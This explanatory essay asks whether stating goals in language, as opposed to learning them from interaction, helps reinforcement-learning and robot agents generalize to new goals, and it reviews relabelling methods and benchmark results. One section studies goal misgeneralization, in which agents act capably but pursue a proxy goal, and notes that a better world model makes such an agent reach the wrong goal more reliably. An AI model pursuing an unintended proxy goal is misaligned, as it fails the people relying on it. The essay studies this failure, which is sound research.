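# Whether giving agents goals in language improves how they generalize those goals, compared with learning from interaction alone

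## What it means to give an agent a goal and for the goal to generalize

A person can give an artificial agent, such as a household robot or a program that plays a video game, a goal by stating it in a sentence. The agent can also learn a goal without words, from rewards, from the states that its own actions produce, or from recordings of somebody doing the task. Researchers disagree about whether language helps the agent with goals that were absent from its training. Some hold that language gives goals a structure, so that "red", "mug" and "in the sink" can be freely recombined to describe new ones. Others hold that an agent builds this structure by acting, and that words only label it. On a third view, the gain comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large collections of text and images before it controls anything.

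Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state s of its surroundings and takes an action a. The surroundings then move to a new state and return a number, the reward. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. Imitation learning instead uses recordings of somebody doing the task, often a person steering a robot by remote control, and training moves the policy towards the recorded actions without using rewards.

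In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) observed that RL agents needed millions or billions of interactions and often did badly on tasks only slightly different from those in training. They proposed language as a remedy because sentences can encode the compositional structure of the world and because pretraining on text gives models prior knowledge. Later work has had to separate these two reasons. The survey also distinguished language-conditional learning, where the sentence is part of the task, from language-assisted learning, where text such as a game manual helps but isn't required. The evidence at the time was thin because most studies used artificial sentences built from simple templates and a small vocabulary. In *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shanahan and Mitchell (2022) also hoped that language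 would help. They wrote that language "pre-packages abstraction" for a human infant, but cautioned that abstractions built on language arguably depend on an earlier capacity to abstract from sensing and moving, which animals without language also have.

### The goal as an input

A policy for a single task needs no goal input, because the task never changes. A robot with many tasks needs a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), which takes the current observation s and a goal g and returns action probabilities. The reward also depends on the goal, so we write it as r_g(s, a). Training maximizes the average over goals of the discounted sum Σ γᵗ r_g(sₜ, aₜ), where γ is either 1 or slightly less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

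*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a pair of a compact code z_g, which the policy receives, and an achievement function R_g, which measures progress. Stating the goal as a sentence replaces only the code, so a person or a program must still judge whether the agent has done what the sentence describes.

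Designers who want a kitchen robot to put a red mug in the sink can give it that goal in at least six forms.

| Form of the goal | What the robot receives | What decides success |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot code | "Goal 4 of 20": twenty numbers, all zero except the fourth | A reward function written for goal 4 |
| Target state | Coordinates for the mug, inside the sink | The mug's distance from those coordinates |
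| Target image | A photograph of the kitchen with the mug in the sink | The similarity of the camera image to the photograph |
| Demonstration | A recording of a person moving the mug | Nothing explicit; the robot has to infer what mattered |
| Formal code | in(mug, sink) AND colour(mug) = red | A program that checks each condition |
| Sentence | "Put the red mug in the sink" | A person, a program or a learned classifier |

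These forms differ in how they represent similarities between goals. A one-hot code doesn't represent them, so the red mug in the sink is as far from the blue mug in the sink as from an open fridge. A one-hot code built for twenty goals also has no code for a twenty-first. With coordinates, nearby targets have similar values, so a network can interpolate between them. The formal code and the sentence are compositional goal codes, which means they are built from parts that also appear in other goals.

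The photograph also specifies more than the sentence does. It fixes the position of the toaster and the light from the window, while the sentence fixes one fact and leaves the rest open. Colas and colleagues give the example of finding a red object or a wooden one, which no single target image can express. But a goal can leave details open without being expressed in language. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) describes policies that accept a set of acceptable states as the goal. The user chooses at test time which variables count, and the training data has no reward labels.

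### Learning from failure by changing the goal

Wordless agents owe much of their ability to handle many goals to hindsight relabelling, which treats a failed attempt as a success at whatever it did achieve. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, introduced the most common version. The problem it addresses is sparse reward. Suppose the robot gets −1 at every step until the mug reaches its target position, and 0 once it is there. An untrained robot almost never gets the mug into the sink, so every attempt earns the same string of −1s and training has nothing to work with. Relabelling proceeds as follows:

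1. The algorithm draws a goal g, the mug at a point in the sink. The robot acts on π(a | s, g), and the mug ends up on the edge of the counter.
2. The algorithm stores every step of the attempt with the goal g and the rewards it earned, all of them −1.
3. A function m reads off the goal that the final state does satisfy, g′ = m(s_T). Here that is simply the mug's actual resting place.
4. The algorithm stores the same steps again with g′ in place of g and recomputes the rewards. The last step now earns 0.
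5. Training draws on both sets of records.

The substitution is valid because the goal affected only which actions the robot chose, not how the kitchen responded to them. It requires an off-policy learning algorithm, which can learn from actions that the current policy would not have taken.

In a toy task where the agent flips one bit at a time to match a target string, the standard algorithm could handle strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and 50 with it. On a simulated robot arm that had to push, slide or lift an object to a target, the algorithm learned none of the three tasks without relabelling and nearly mastered all of them with it. Andrychowicz and colleagues also noted that a neural network trained this way can learn to reach a goal that it never observed in training. So interaction alone yields some goal generalization, but the goals in the arm experiments were positions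 in space, each given by three numbers, and the designers had supplied this representation.

The method in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) assumes that the reward is binary and that a function maps each state to the unique goal it achieves. The second assumption holds trivially when goals are coordinates, but it fails when they are sentences, because many sentences can be true of the same state. Relabelling with sentences therefore needs a source of descriptions.

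### Four tests that share a name

"Generalization" covers several problems. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) stresses this for the zero-shot case, in which the agent gets no further training in the test situation. The survey adds that an improvement on one problem may even do harm on another. For robots, *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) starts from a household task such as "put carrot on plate" and sorts possible changes by whether they alter what the robot sees, the instruction or the required movement. A study of goals needs to distinguish four tests. Suppose a robot has learned to put red mugs, blue mugs and blue bowls in the sink.

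One form of generalization is pursuing *a known goal in a new scene*. For example, a robot trained to put the red mug in the sink must do so in another kitchen or under different lighting. The goal code is the same as in training, so a better one would help little. Many RL benchmarks test this form of generalization. In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, the standard protocol is to train a policy on 200 levels of a game and test it on the full range of levels.

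The robot may also face a new combination of known parts, such as a red bowl when it has learned about red objects and bowls only separately. Kirk and colleagues, following work on language, call the ability to handle such combinations systematicity, though the usual term is "systematic generalization". *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) tests this ability in a grid world with commands such as "walk to the yellow square". A recurrent network trained on more than 300,000 demonstrations produced exactly the right actions 97.7% of the time on a random split of the data. On red squares, a pairing of colour and shape held out of the training set, it did so only 23.5% of the time, with a standard deviation of about 22 points over three runs. The result is old and is weak evidence about current models, but it shows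 that a policy can receive a compositional code and fail to use it compositionally.

"Put the crimson mug in the sink" expresses the same goal as "put the red mug in the sink" with a different word. Luketina and colleagues pointed out that a system cannot handle synonyms it hasn't seen unless it has knowledge from another source, such as a pretrained language model. Replacing "carrot" with "zucchini" changes the object's appearance and the grasp it requires as well as the word, so Gao and colleagues treat this separately from rephrasing. An agent that doesn't use words cannot be given an equivalent of a synonym test, so a good score on one cannot show that goals given in language generalize better than those learned from interaction alone.

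Suppose a red mug was always the only thing on the counter during training. "Put the red mug in the sink" and "put whatever is on the counter in the sink" would then earn identical rewards. This training is confounded, because no amount of reward from it can show which goal the designers meant. A test with the mug on the table and a bowl on the counter would distinguish the two goals.

There is some direct evidence against using a score on one generalization test in place of a score on another. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are robot policies built on models pretrained on images and text. They take camera images and an instruction as input and output actions. Gao and colleagues tested three VLAs and checked whether a model that did well under one type of change also did well under another. The average correlation was 0.84 between purely visual changes, 0.02 between changes from different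 categories, and −0.07 between changes that affected only the wording. These coefficients are rough because they come from only three models, but they don't support combining all the results into one generalization score.

### Failing to act well and acting well on the wrong goal

In the kitchen with the bowl on the counter, the robot may knock the bowl over and freeze, which is a failure of competence, or pick it up neatly and set it in the sink, which is goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralization as low reward in a new environment from an agent that still acts capably but appears to optimize some reward R′ other than the intended R. In one of the paper's examples, a game-playing agent ran past the coin it had learned to reach. Formally, an agent counts as pursuing the wrong goal if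 the intended reward is low and its observed behaviour τ is more likely to come from something that optimizes a reward than from a fixed, unoptimized rule, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add a condition: the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little tuning would get it to perform the task well. If the robot could not lift a mug from the table even after such tuning, it lacks the skill. They also drop the restriction to RL and do not require the system to represent a goal internally. One of their trained agents, which had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, showed both a failure of skill and a failure of goal generalization. It got stuck when its view was flipped upside down, but when it had a misleading partner it navigated skilfully and visited the spheres in the wrong order.

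Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for the wrong-goal failure. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but diverge from it later. Neither precondition guarantees the failure. The distinction between lacking skill and pursuing the wrong goal matters for any claim about language because a remedy for one failure can aggravate the other. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a learned model of the world. A more accurate model makes the agent less clumsy, but if it plans towards the wrong goal, it will also reach that goal more reliably. An instruction-trained robot might likewise perform better in new kitchens without getting better at telling the mug from whatever is on the counter.

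### What changes when someone adds language

An experimenter who replaces a wordless agent with one that takes instructions usually changes four things at once.

Giving goals in language changes the goal code, typically from an arbitrary index or an image to a string of reusable parts. Most arguments for language are about this change, but a formal code would make the same change.

Giving goals in language also changes the supervision, because someone must label states or recordings with sentences. From those labels, the learner gets information about which differences between states matter to people. This can help even when the policy never receives a verbal goal. Shanahan and Mitchell describe an experiment by Lampinen and colleagues in which an agent had to find the odd one out among several objects. Having to describe the objects during training improved its performance at test time,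 when no language was required.

Stating a goal in words often lets an agent use pretrained knowledge. A model pretrained on text about mugs and crockery has some basis for treating "crimson" like "red" before the robot moves. It can't use that knowledge when the goal is given as a one-hot code.

Finally, giving goals in language tends to increase the variety of tasks, because new goals are easy to write down. Variety can affect learning even without language. In robot-arm experiments that used no words, Andrychowicz and colleagues found that the agent learned faster when training episodes had many different goals than when they all had the same one.

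A fair comparison between an agent given goals in language and one given goals in another code trains both on the same goals in the same proportions, with the same amount of interaction or the same demonstrations, and the same information about which states count as success. Their networks should be the same size and start from the same pretrained weights, or from none. Both codes must also be able to express the test goals. This rules out the most convenient control, a one-hot code, which gives each goal its own index. Training never adjusts the weights for an index it doesn't include, so the agent without language is bound to fail on new goals. A formal code or a list of attributes is a better control because it has reusable parts but no words. The test scenes should also permit more than one task, since otherwise the agent can infer the task from the objects in view and ignore the instruction.

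Few robot experiments come close to meeting this standard, although some vary one factor at a time. Gao and colleagues compared two VLAs that differed mainly in the size of their language model, which had 7 billion parameters in one and 0.5 billion in the other. When the wording of instructions changed, average success was 0.35 with the larger model and 0.18 with the smaller, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Training on a larger and more diverse set of robot data raised success under changes such as object position and shape from 0.22 to 0.48 (p = 0.028). Both comparisons are between agents that take instructions, so they provide evidence about the effects of pretraining and data but not about the effect of the instruction itself. Pretraining is also the hardest factor to equalize, because a model trained on text has no counterpart that differs only in lacking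 language. The nearest substitute is a model pretrained on images alone, which has learned from different data about different things.

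## The case that language supplies the structure of goals

The contribution of sentences themselves is easier to see in agents without pretrained knowledge. Most researchers who hold that language gives goals a reusable structure have tested the idea on such agents, which are small networks trained from random weights on simple, often artificial sentences.

### Parts, regions and distinctions

In *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) propose that agents that set their own goals should learn from human language much as children do. Their argument starts from the fact that sentences share parts. They report that agents that have learned to grasp blue objects and to put green objects on the table can grasp green ones without further training.

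A sentence also describes a set of states, as Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*. "Red ball in front of blue cube" is true of infinitely many arrangements, which may look nothing alike. When the goal is a target state instead, any state within a small distance ε of it usually counts as success, but this covers only the close neighbours of one arrangement. A designer can turn any such target into a statement ("the objects are within ε of these positions"), but most statements don't correspond to a single target. Jiang and colleagues therefore regard language as a strict generalization of goal states.

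Language also reflects which distinctions matter to people. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), in *Learning with Latent Language*, note that people can easily communicate "left of the circle" but not "mean saturation of the first five pixels in the third column". They infer that a language contains information about which abstractions people find useful, and that a learner can use those abstractions too. Colas and colleagues describe how this might work inside a policy. If people repeatedly ask an agent to grasp red objects, attending to colour makes it easier to choose the right action, and the network's representations of different red objects become more alike.

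Andreas and colleagues argue that natural language, unlike a formal code, doesn't require anyone to design the basic terms. For example, a network can learn from captions how to recognize a small dog, even though programmers can't write down a rule for doing so.

Colas and colleagues concede that goals with similar wording don't always work the same way. Feeding a cat is not quite like feeding a plant, although both involve bringing something to the thing being fed. They defend recombination as a way to make a good first guess about a new goal, and the agent may have to correct that guess.

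### Twenty goals and nine words

Suppose an agent must push one of several objects that come in five colours and four shapes, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 possible goals. With a one-hot code, the network has to learn 20 separate goal vectors. With a word code, it needs only nine, five for the colours and four for the shapes, and it can represent "red cube" as the sum v_red + v_cube. If the objects also come in three sizes, the one-hot code needs 60 vectors and the word code 12.

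The designers now leave "red cube" out of training and keep the other 19 goals.

| | One-hot code | Word code |
|---|---|---|
| Input for "red cube" | 20 numbers, one of them 1 | 9 numbers, two of them 1 |
| Overlap with the input for "red ball" | 0 | 1 |
| Overlap with the input for "blue ball" | 0 | 0 |
| Training goals that adjust the vectors for "red cube" | 0 | 7 |

In the one-hot network, the vector for "red cube" keeps its random starting values. In the word network, training on three other red goals adjusts v_red, and training on four other cube goals adjusts v_cube. Both vectors therefore already carry information about what to look for when the network first receives the instruction "push the red cube".

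This makes recombination possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the rest of the network still has to use the two vectors separately. One network might check each object for the right colour and the right shape, then push the object that passes both checks, which will work for the red cube. Another might learn 19 unrelated responses, one for each vector sum in training, and respond arbitrarily to the twentieth. Both get the same reward in training, so the reward doesn't determine which one training produces.

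Whether training produces a network that memorizes or one that generalizes systematically depends on the architecture, the variety of the data and the details of optimization. The network that failed on most red squares in Ruis and colleagues' test was evidently closer to memorizing. Colas and colleagues note that designers can build systematic generalization into a modular network, and that it can also emerge in a plain network under the right environmental conditions.

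### An agent that gives itself instructions

Jiang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of these ideas, using an agent that pushes coloured objects around a simulated table. In the simpler version there are five balls of different colours, and each action pushes one ball in one of eight directions. The agent has a high-level policy that chooses instructions in English and a low-level policy that carries them out.

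Training the low-level policy requires a labeller, Ω, and a checker, Ψ. The labeller takes a state s and returns a set of statements that describe it, such as that the red ball is to the right of the purple ball. The checker takes a state and an instruction g and returns 1 if g is true in that state and 0 if it isn't. The low-level policy receives a reward of 1 only when its push makes the instruction true, so that Ψ(sₜ, g) = 0 before the push and Ψ(sₜ₊₁, g) = 1 after it. In these experiments, Ω and Ψ were programs that could read the objects' locations from a stored graph. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a person could replace these programs, as could an image-captioning model paired with a model that answers questions about images.

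Instructions in words make sparse reward harder to deal with. An agent with a target position can at least measure how far away it is, but there is no useful measure of distance between sentences, so it is hard to give partial credit for a near miss. Jiang and colleagues' solution is a form of hindsight relabelling in which the labeller supplies the new goals:

1. The low-level policy receives the instruction g, to put the red ball in front of the blue ball.
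2. It pushes the red ball, which ends up to the right of the purple ball instead. Since Ψ(sₜ₊₁, g) = 0, the reward is 0.
3. The program finds the statements that were false before the push and are true after it. One of them is g′, that the red ball is to the right of the purple ball.
4. It stores the same push again with g′ as the instruction and a reward of 1.
5. Earlier pushes may have helped too. For each of them, the program draws four later moments at which some statement became true, and stores the early push with that statement and a discounted reward. With γ = 0.9, a push made three steps before the statement came true earns 0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

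The low-level policy π_l(a | s, g) encodes the instruction with a recurrent network, which processes the words in order and produces a single vector. That vector determines how much weight each pair of objects gets when the policy estimates the value of each push. The instructions describe relations between pairs of objects, so the designers had already fitted this part of the network to the task.

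Once the low-level policy is trained, the high-level policy π_h(g | s) learns to choose instructions for it. The high-level policy observes the table and chooses an instruction, the low-level policy follows it for five steps, and the high-level policy then chooses again. In one task, the agent had to satisfy ten constraints on the positions of the balls. In the others, it had to order the balls by colour or arrange four of them around a fifth. The agent received a success signal only when every constraint held at once.

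The two-level agent learned all three tasks, using the same low-level policy for each. A standard algorithm without a hierarchy learned two of them, but none when it had to work from images. Two earlier hierarchical methods learned none. Jiang and colleagues counted the steps used to train the low-level policy when they compared learning speeds.

This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of language, however, because the rival methods had less to learn from. Option-critic has to discover its own sub-policies from the reward for the whole task. It had no access to the labeller Ω or the checker Ψ, and Jiang and colleagues call its failure unsurprising. HIRO sets target states for its low-level policy, which in this test were the positions of all five balls. Its poor results may reflect the sparse reward, as Jiang and colleagues suggest, or the need to specify all five positions when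 only two matter. A fair comparison would give the rival methods the same labeller and checker but express the goals in a non-linguistic code.

The high-level policy also made little use of the structure of language. It chose from a fixed list of 80 instructions in the simpler version and 240 in a version with cubes, balls and cylinders. It treated each instruction as a separate action, so similar wording did not help it apply what it learned about one instruction to another. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also tried a high-level policy that produced its own instructions with a small generator trained on 10,000 sampled instructions. This policy performed about as well as the fixed-list policy on the colour-sorting task they used to test it.

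### The same instructions in other codes

The low-level policy provides better evidence, because Jiang and colleagues kept the instructions and the relabelling the same and changed only how the policy received the instructions. They used synonyms and paraphrases to expand 600 instructions to more than 10,000. They measured performance as the average number of instructions the policy completed in a 100-step episode.

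With 600 instructions, the policy given one-hot codes did as well as the policy given sentences, or better. As the number of instructions grew, the one-hot policy's performance fell quickly, and the policy that read sentences learned faster. How strongly this supports language depends on how Jiang and colleagues enlarged the one-hot code. They gave each of the same 600 instructions 4, 10 or 20 separate codes, for up to 12,000 in all. With 20 codes, the network had to learn 20 unrelated vectors for a single goal, each with about a twentieth of the experience. This mimics what happens when every paraphrase gets its own index. But a designer could give all the paraphrases of one goal the same index, which would return the agent to the 600-code case, where sentences had no advantage.

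Another comparison tested a policy that received the words of each instruction without their order. Its bag-of-words code lists how often each word occurs, so "the red ball behind the blue ball" and "the blue ball behind the red ball" become identical. This policy improved faster at first, probably because recurrent networks are hard to train, but levelled off at around 8 instructions per episode, while the policy that read full sentences went much higher. Goals about relations therefore need a code that represents which object plays which role, in addition to having reusable parts.

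In the most informative control, Jiang and colleagues replaced the sentences given to the policy with vectors that kept all their information but hid their structure. The vectors came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a vector and then reconstructs the input from it. They trained it on the 600 instructions, and it reconstructed every one perfectly.

Jiang and colleagues then divided the 600 instructions in two ways. A random split used 70% for training and 30% for testing. In a systematic split, no training instruction had the word "red" in its first half and every test instruction did. The table shows how many instructions each policy completed per episode.

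| Goal code | Random split, training | Random split, test | Systematic split, training | Systematic split, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 21.50 | 21.49 | 20.09 | 8.13 |
| Autoencoder vectors | 6.26 | 5.78 | 7.54 | 0.76 |
| Random policy | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

On the systematic split, the policy that read sentences kept 40% of its training performance, while the policy given autoencoder vectors kept 10%. The sentence-reading policy scored 8.13 on the test instructions, far above the random policy's 0.18, so it must have carried over something it had learned about the parts of the instructions. Unlike a one-hot code, the autoencoder had valid codes for the test instructions, so the comparison did not guarantee that the policy using it would fail.

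But the policy that read sentences still lost 60% of its performance when a familiar kind of instruction had one colour word in a new position, which is about the simplest form of recombination. If the network had fully separated colours from relations, it would have lost almost nothing, as it did on the random split. Compositional instructions therefore produced only partly compositional behaviour.

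The autoencoder comparison is also a weaker test of compositionality than the paper's label for it, "non-compositional", suggests. On the random split, the autoencoder agent kept 92% of its performance on new instructions, which would be unlikely if its codes for related goals had nothing in common. Jiang and colleagues say that the codes may still be compositional to some degree. The agent's main weakness was on the training instructions, where it scored only a third as high as the agent given sentences. Part of that gap may come from how the codes were learned. The network that read the sentences was trained with reward, while the autoencoder was trained only to reproduce text, which doesn't require it to arrange goals in a way that is useful for acting.

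### When goals are combined

*ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) made a similar comparison in a first-person video game. The agent starts in a room with several objects and receives an instruction such as "Go to the green torch". At the end of an episode, a simulated teacher describes an object the agent reached. The algorithm stores the episode again with that description as the goal and a reward of 1, and once more with a description of an object the agent didn't reach and a reward of 0.

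They trained three agents, each with its goals encoded differently. The first received each goal as a one-hot index. The second received the sentence itself, read by a recurrent network trained from scratch along with the policy. The third received a vector from InferLite, a sentence encoder that was pretrained on other text and kept fixed during training. All three agents had the same teacher.

For goals with one target in a room of seven objects, every agent succeeded about 80% of the time on instructions from training, however the instructions were encoded. But the encoding did affect what the networks learned. When Chan and colleagues compared the internal vectors for different instructions, those from both sentence-reading agents grouped by colour and type of object, while those from the agent given one-hot codes were almost uncorrelated. So an agent can learn well-organized representations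 of its goals without performing better on the goals it trained on.

The difference appeared when each instruction joined two targets, as in "Go to the red torch and Go to the pillar". The agent given sentences and a recurrent network succeeded on 97% of the composed goals from training, compared with 24% for the one-hot agent. Both agents had practised these goals, so the usual objection that a one-hot code cannot express a goal outside its list does not apply. Pairing targets produces many goals that each get little practice, and the one-hot agent can't apply what it learned about "torch and pillar" to "torch and skull".

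The objection does apply to Chan and colleagues' test on composed instructions that were absent from training. The recurrent network reached 83% on these, but the one-hot agent could not be tested on them. The 83% is good evidence that the agent recombined familiar words, but it doesn't show that the agent did better than one trained without words. A better control would have been a code with two indices, one for each target. This code contains no words, but it would let an agent reuse what it had learned about torches in every pair that includes one. Chan and colleagues didn't test it, and all their figures come from only two training runs.

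Much of the gain in their experiment depended on the teacher. Without relabelling, the agent that read sentences succeeded on about 12% of composed goals and the one-hot agent on 2%. Relabelling raised the one-hot agent to 24% and the sentence-reading agent to 97%. On single-target goals, though, the agent learned about as well when the teacher's advice stopped after the first 1% of training.

Finally, Chan and colleagues replaced one word in each single-target instruction with a synonym the agent had never seen, such as "crimson" for "red" or "column" for "pillar". The agent with the pretrained encoder succeeded on 66% of instructions from training and 62% of held-out ones, because InferLite gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. But on new combinations of familiar words, the pretrained encoder reached only 62%, against 83% for the network trained from scratch. In this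 experiment, pretraining helped the agent understand new words but did not help it recombine familiar ones.

### Language in training but not at test time

In these experiments the agent reads a sentence when it is tested. Andreas and colleagues asked whether language can also help a learner that never receives a description of its task. The learner has to work out the task from examples or rewards, and language supplies the hypotheses it searches.

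During pretraining, people or programs provide a description w for each of many tasks. A network f(x; η, w) learns weights η that turn an input x and a description into the right output y:

η* = argmin_η Σ L(f(x; η, w), y),

where L measures the error. For a new task the learner keeps η* fixed and looks for the description that best fits the few examples it has:

w* = argmin_w Σ L(f(x; η*, w), y).

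The learner can't check every string of words, so a second network, trained on the same descriptions, proposes 10 or 100 candidates. The learner tries each one and keeps the best.

In one test, the learner saw four images that shared some feature, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and had to decide whether a fifth belonged with them. It was right 70% of the time, compared with 64% for a similar method without language and 50% for guessing. In another test, it saw five words altered by a hidden rule and had to alter a sixth in the same way. It succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 62% for the method without language.

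Another control in these experiments separates the effect of training on descriptions from the effect of using language to represent hypotheses. Andreas and colleagues trained a further network to predict the descriptions as an extra task, but did not require its decisions to pass through them. This network also scored 64% on the image test, and it scored 59% on the altered words, slightly worse than the method without language. On the visual concepts that were new in the validation data, however, it reached 69%, compared with 72% for the full method and 62% for the method without language. Most of the gain on these new concepts may therefore have come from training on the descriptions.

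Much of the benefit also came from trying several descriptions. In validation, the full method got 66% of the altered words right with one proposed description, the same as the method without language, and 80% with 100. Descriptions helped because the learner could check each one against its examples and discard the bad ones. When regular expressions, a formal notation for text patterns, replaced English, the score with 100 proposals was 76%, so English had at most a small advantage.

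The test closest to learning a goal was a treasure hunt on small maps. In each task, the treasure lay at a fixed distance and direction from a landmark, which moved from map to map. The agent earned a reward only by digging in the right place. Its observations didn't indicate that landmarks and offsets mattered, but the human descriptions used in pretraining did. Pretraining covered 250 tasks and also used expert policies with access to the treasure's location. On 50 further tasks, the agent received no description. It sampled 100 descriptions, followed each as an instruction, and kept the one that earned the most reward, using 1,000 episodes in all.

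With the chosen description, the agent immediately earned more reward than a rival that had learned a separate wordless vector for each task, and ordinary reinforcement learning then improved it further. It had this advantage because a random change to a network's weights usually produces aimless movement, whereas a random sentence from this set sends the agent to a definite place near a landmark. However, the people who wrote the descriptions had, in effect, told the agent which kinds of rule to consider, while the rival had to discover this from the tasks.

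More recent work suggests that labels can help even when language isn't used to express goals or describe hypotheses. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) trained teams of agents on tasks such as hunting prey on a grid. While learning from reward, each agent also learned to describe what it saw in a tiny language of phrases such as "Prey North", and to interpret its partners' messages. Across five tasks, with seven runs each, these teams outperformed teams that had to invent their own signals.

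To test whether better communication explained the gain, Toquebiau and colleagues also trained agents to produce descriptions but prevented them from sending any. On the hunting task, these agents still did better than silent agents without language training. The language-trained agents' networks had learned to represent observations in an orderly way, with "North East" lying between "North" and "East". This result extends Shanahan and Mitchell's finding that requiring agents to describe objects during training improved behaviour that involved no words.

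The result is limited evidence about goal generalization. Each team had one task, and the test of generalization was whether agents could cooperate with partners from other teams. They could, with a moderate loss of performance, but they did not have to pursue a new goal. A hand-written program supplied the descriptions, and Toquebiau and colleagues designed the language to mention only what mattered for the task. The agents without language had no equivalent hint that the prey's location was the important part of what they saw.

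### Inventing goals by swapping words

If goals have parts, an agent can also make up new goals. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduced IMAGINE, an agent based on this idea. It plays in a two-dimensional world with 32 types of object, including animals, plants and furniture. It can move, grasp things, and make animals and plants grow by bringing them supplies. Nobody gives it instructions or rewards. At the end of each episode, a program standing in for a parent describes what happened in phrases such as "grasp red lion", and the agent adds these to its list of possible goals.

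The agent forms new goals by swapping words in sentences it already knows. If two known sentences differ in only one word, it treats those two words as interchangeable. For example, "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" make "grasp" and "grow" interchangeable, so the agent can derive "grow green tree" from "grasp green tree", even if it has never seen a tree grow. Some of the resulting goals are impossible, such as "grow red lamp". A one-hot code has no parts to swap, although a list of attributes does.

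The agent can practise an invented goal only if it can tell when it has succeeded, and the parent program describes only goals from the training set. IMAGINE therefore learns a reward function, R(s, g), from the descriptions it has received. Each sentence the program used to describe a final state counts as a positive example, and each known sentence it left out counts as a negative one. To practise "grow green tree", the agent needs R to judge success correctly for a sentence outside its training data. If R fails to recombine "grow" and "tree", it will reward the agent for practising the wrong thing.

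Colas and colleagues reserved a set of test goals made from familiar words in unfamiliar combinations, which the parent program never mentioned. In their 2022 essay, they report that imagining goals led the agent to interact more with objects and improved its systematic generalization, because it could train on a wider set of goals. This supports the claim that agents can use language to extend their own training. It doesn't test whether agents with language generalize better than agents without it, because all the agents compared learned from sentences. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) notes that IMAGINE is not fully proficient in language, since it learns only simplified sentences built on fixed patterns.

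The designers also supplied some of the structure themselves. IMAGINE receives each object as a separate list of features, including its type, colour, size and position, and applies the same small network to every object, so it can apply what it learns about a lion's colour to a tree's. Colas and colleagues state that they built this assumption into the model because systematic generalization can occur when objects share attributes. An agent that had to find the objects and their colours in an image would have more to learn before word-swapping could help.

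Even in this simple world, a correctly worded goal doesn't determine the right behaviour. Animals grow when the agent brings them food or water, but plants grow only with water. An agent that has learned to grow lions with food will fail if it uses the same method for "grow green tree". Swapping words gives the agent a goal worth trying, but it has to act to learn that trees need water.

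## The case that interaction supplies the structure of goals

The agents that generalized from sentences also spent their training pushing, grasping or walking up to coloured objects, so they may have learned some of what they know about colour and shape from interacting with the objects rather than from the words. Researchers who attribute most of the generalization to interaction expect an agent to separate colour from shape whenever doing so earns reward. They think words name distinctions that the agent would have learned to make anyway.

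### Why a varied world might force abstraction

In a 2021 paper, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton of DeepMind proposed the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which holds that one can understand every attribute of intelligence as helping an agent maximize reward in its environment. On this view, perception, memory, planning and language need no training objectives of their own, because an agent that maximizes a single reward in a demanding enough environment will have to acquire them. A lecture based on the paper, McGill University's *Reward is Enough*, suggests that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title.

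One of the lecture's examples is a kitchen robot that maximizes cleanliness. Suppose it has to put 20 kinds of object in 10 places. It could learn a separate routine for each of the 200 pairings of object and place, or it could learn how to handle each object and how to reach each place, which makes 30 things to learn. If the same few pairings come up every day, both approaches earn the same reward. If the household keeps producing new pairings, a robot with separate routines loses reward on those it has never practised, while a robot that learned the 30 parts can combine them. The variety of pairings therefore favours learning reusable parts, an effect that Colas and colleagues attribute to sentences with shared words.

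Reward can also define a category without naming it. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with Sutton, Stephen Hanson describes a rat that gets food for pushing a lever. The rat can use its mouth or either paw, or occasionally bounce into the lever. All of these earn the same food, so the rat has no reason to distinguish them. Sutton agrees that agents need this kind of abstraction over their actions. He also narrows the hypothesis by saying that reward is enough to specify the problem but not to solve it. To maximize reward, the agent has to build a model that predicts where its behaviour will lead. Under the hypothesis, then, agents can have rich internal abstractions, which they develop by pursuing reward.

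Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, extend the argument to an AI field that language models now dominate. They predict that data from agents' own actions will eventually dwarf what people have written. They also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought. They write that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of animism, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking only by testing it against the world.

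Andreas and colleagues argue that language helps because it contains the distinctions people find useful, but some of those distinctions may be mistaken or may not suit a robot with a different body. Both sides also use children as an example. Colas and colleagues emphasize what children learn from language, whereas Silver, according to Physics World, showed an audience a video of a baby crawling around a room, picking up toys and putting them down.

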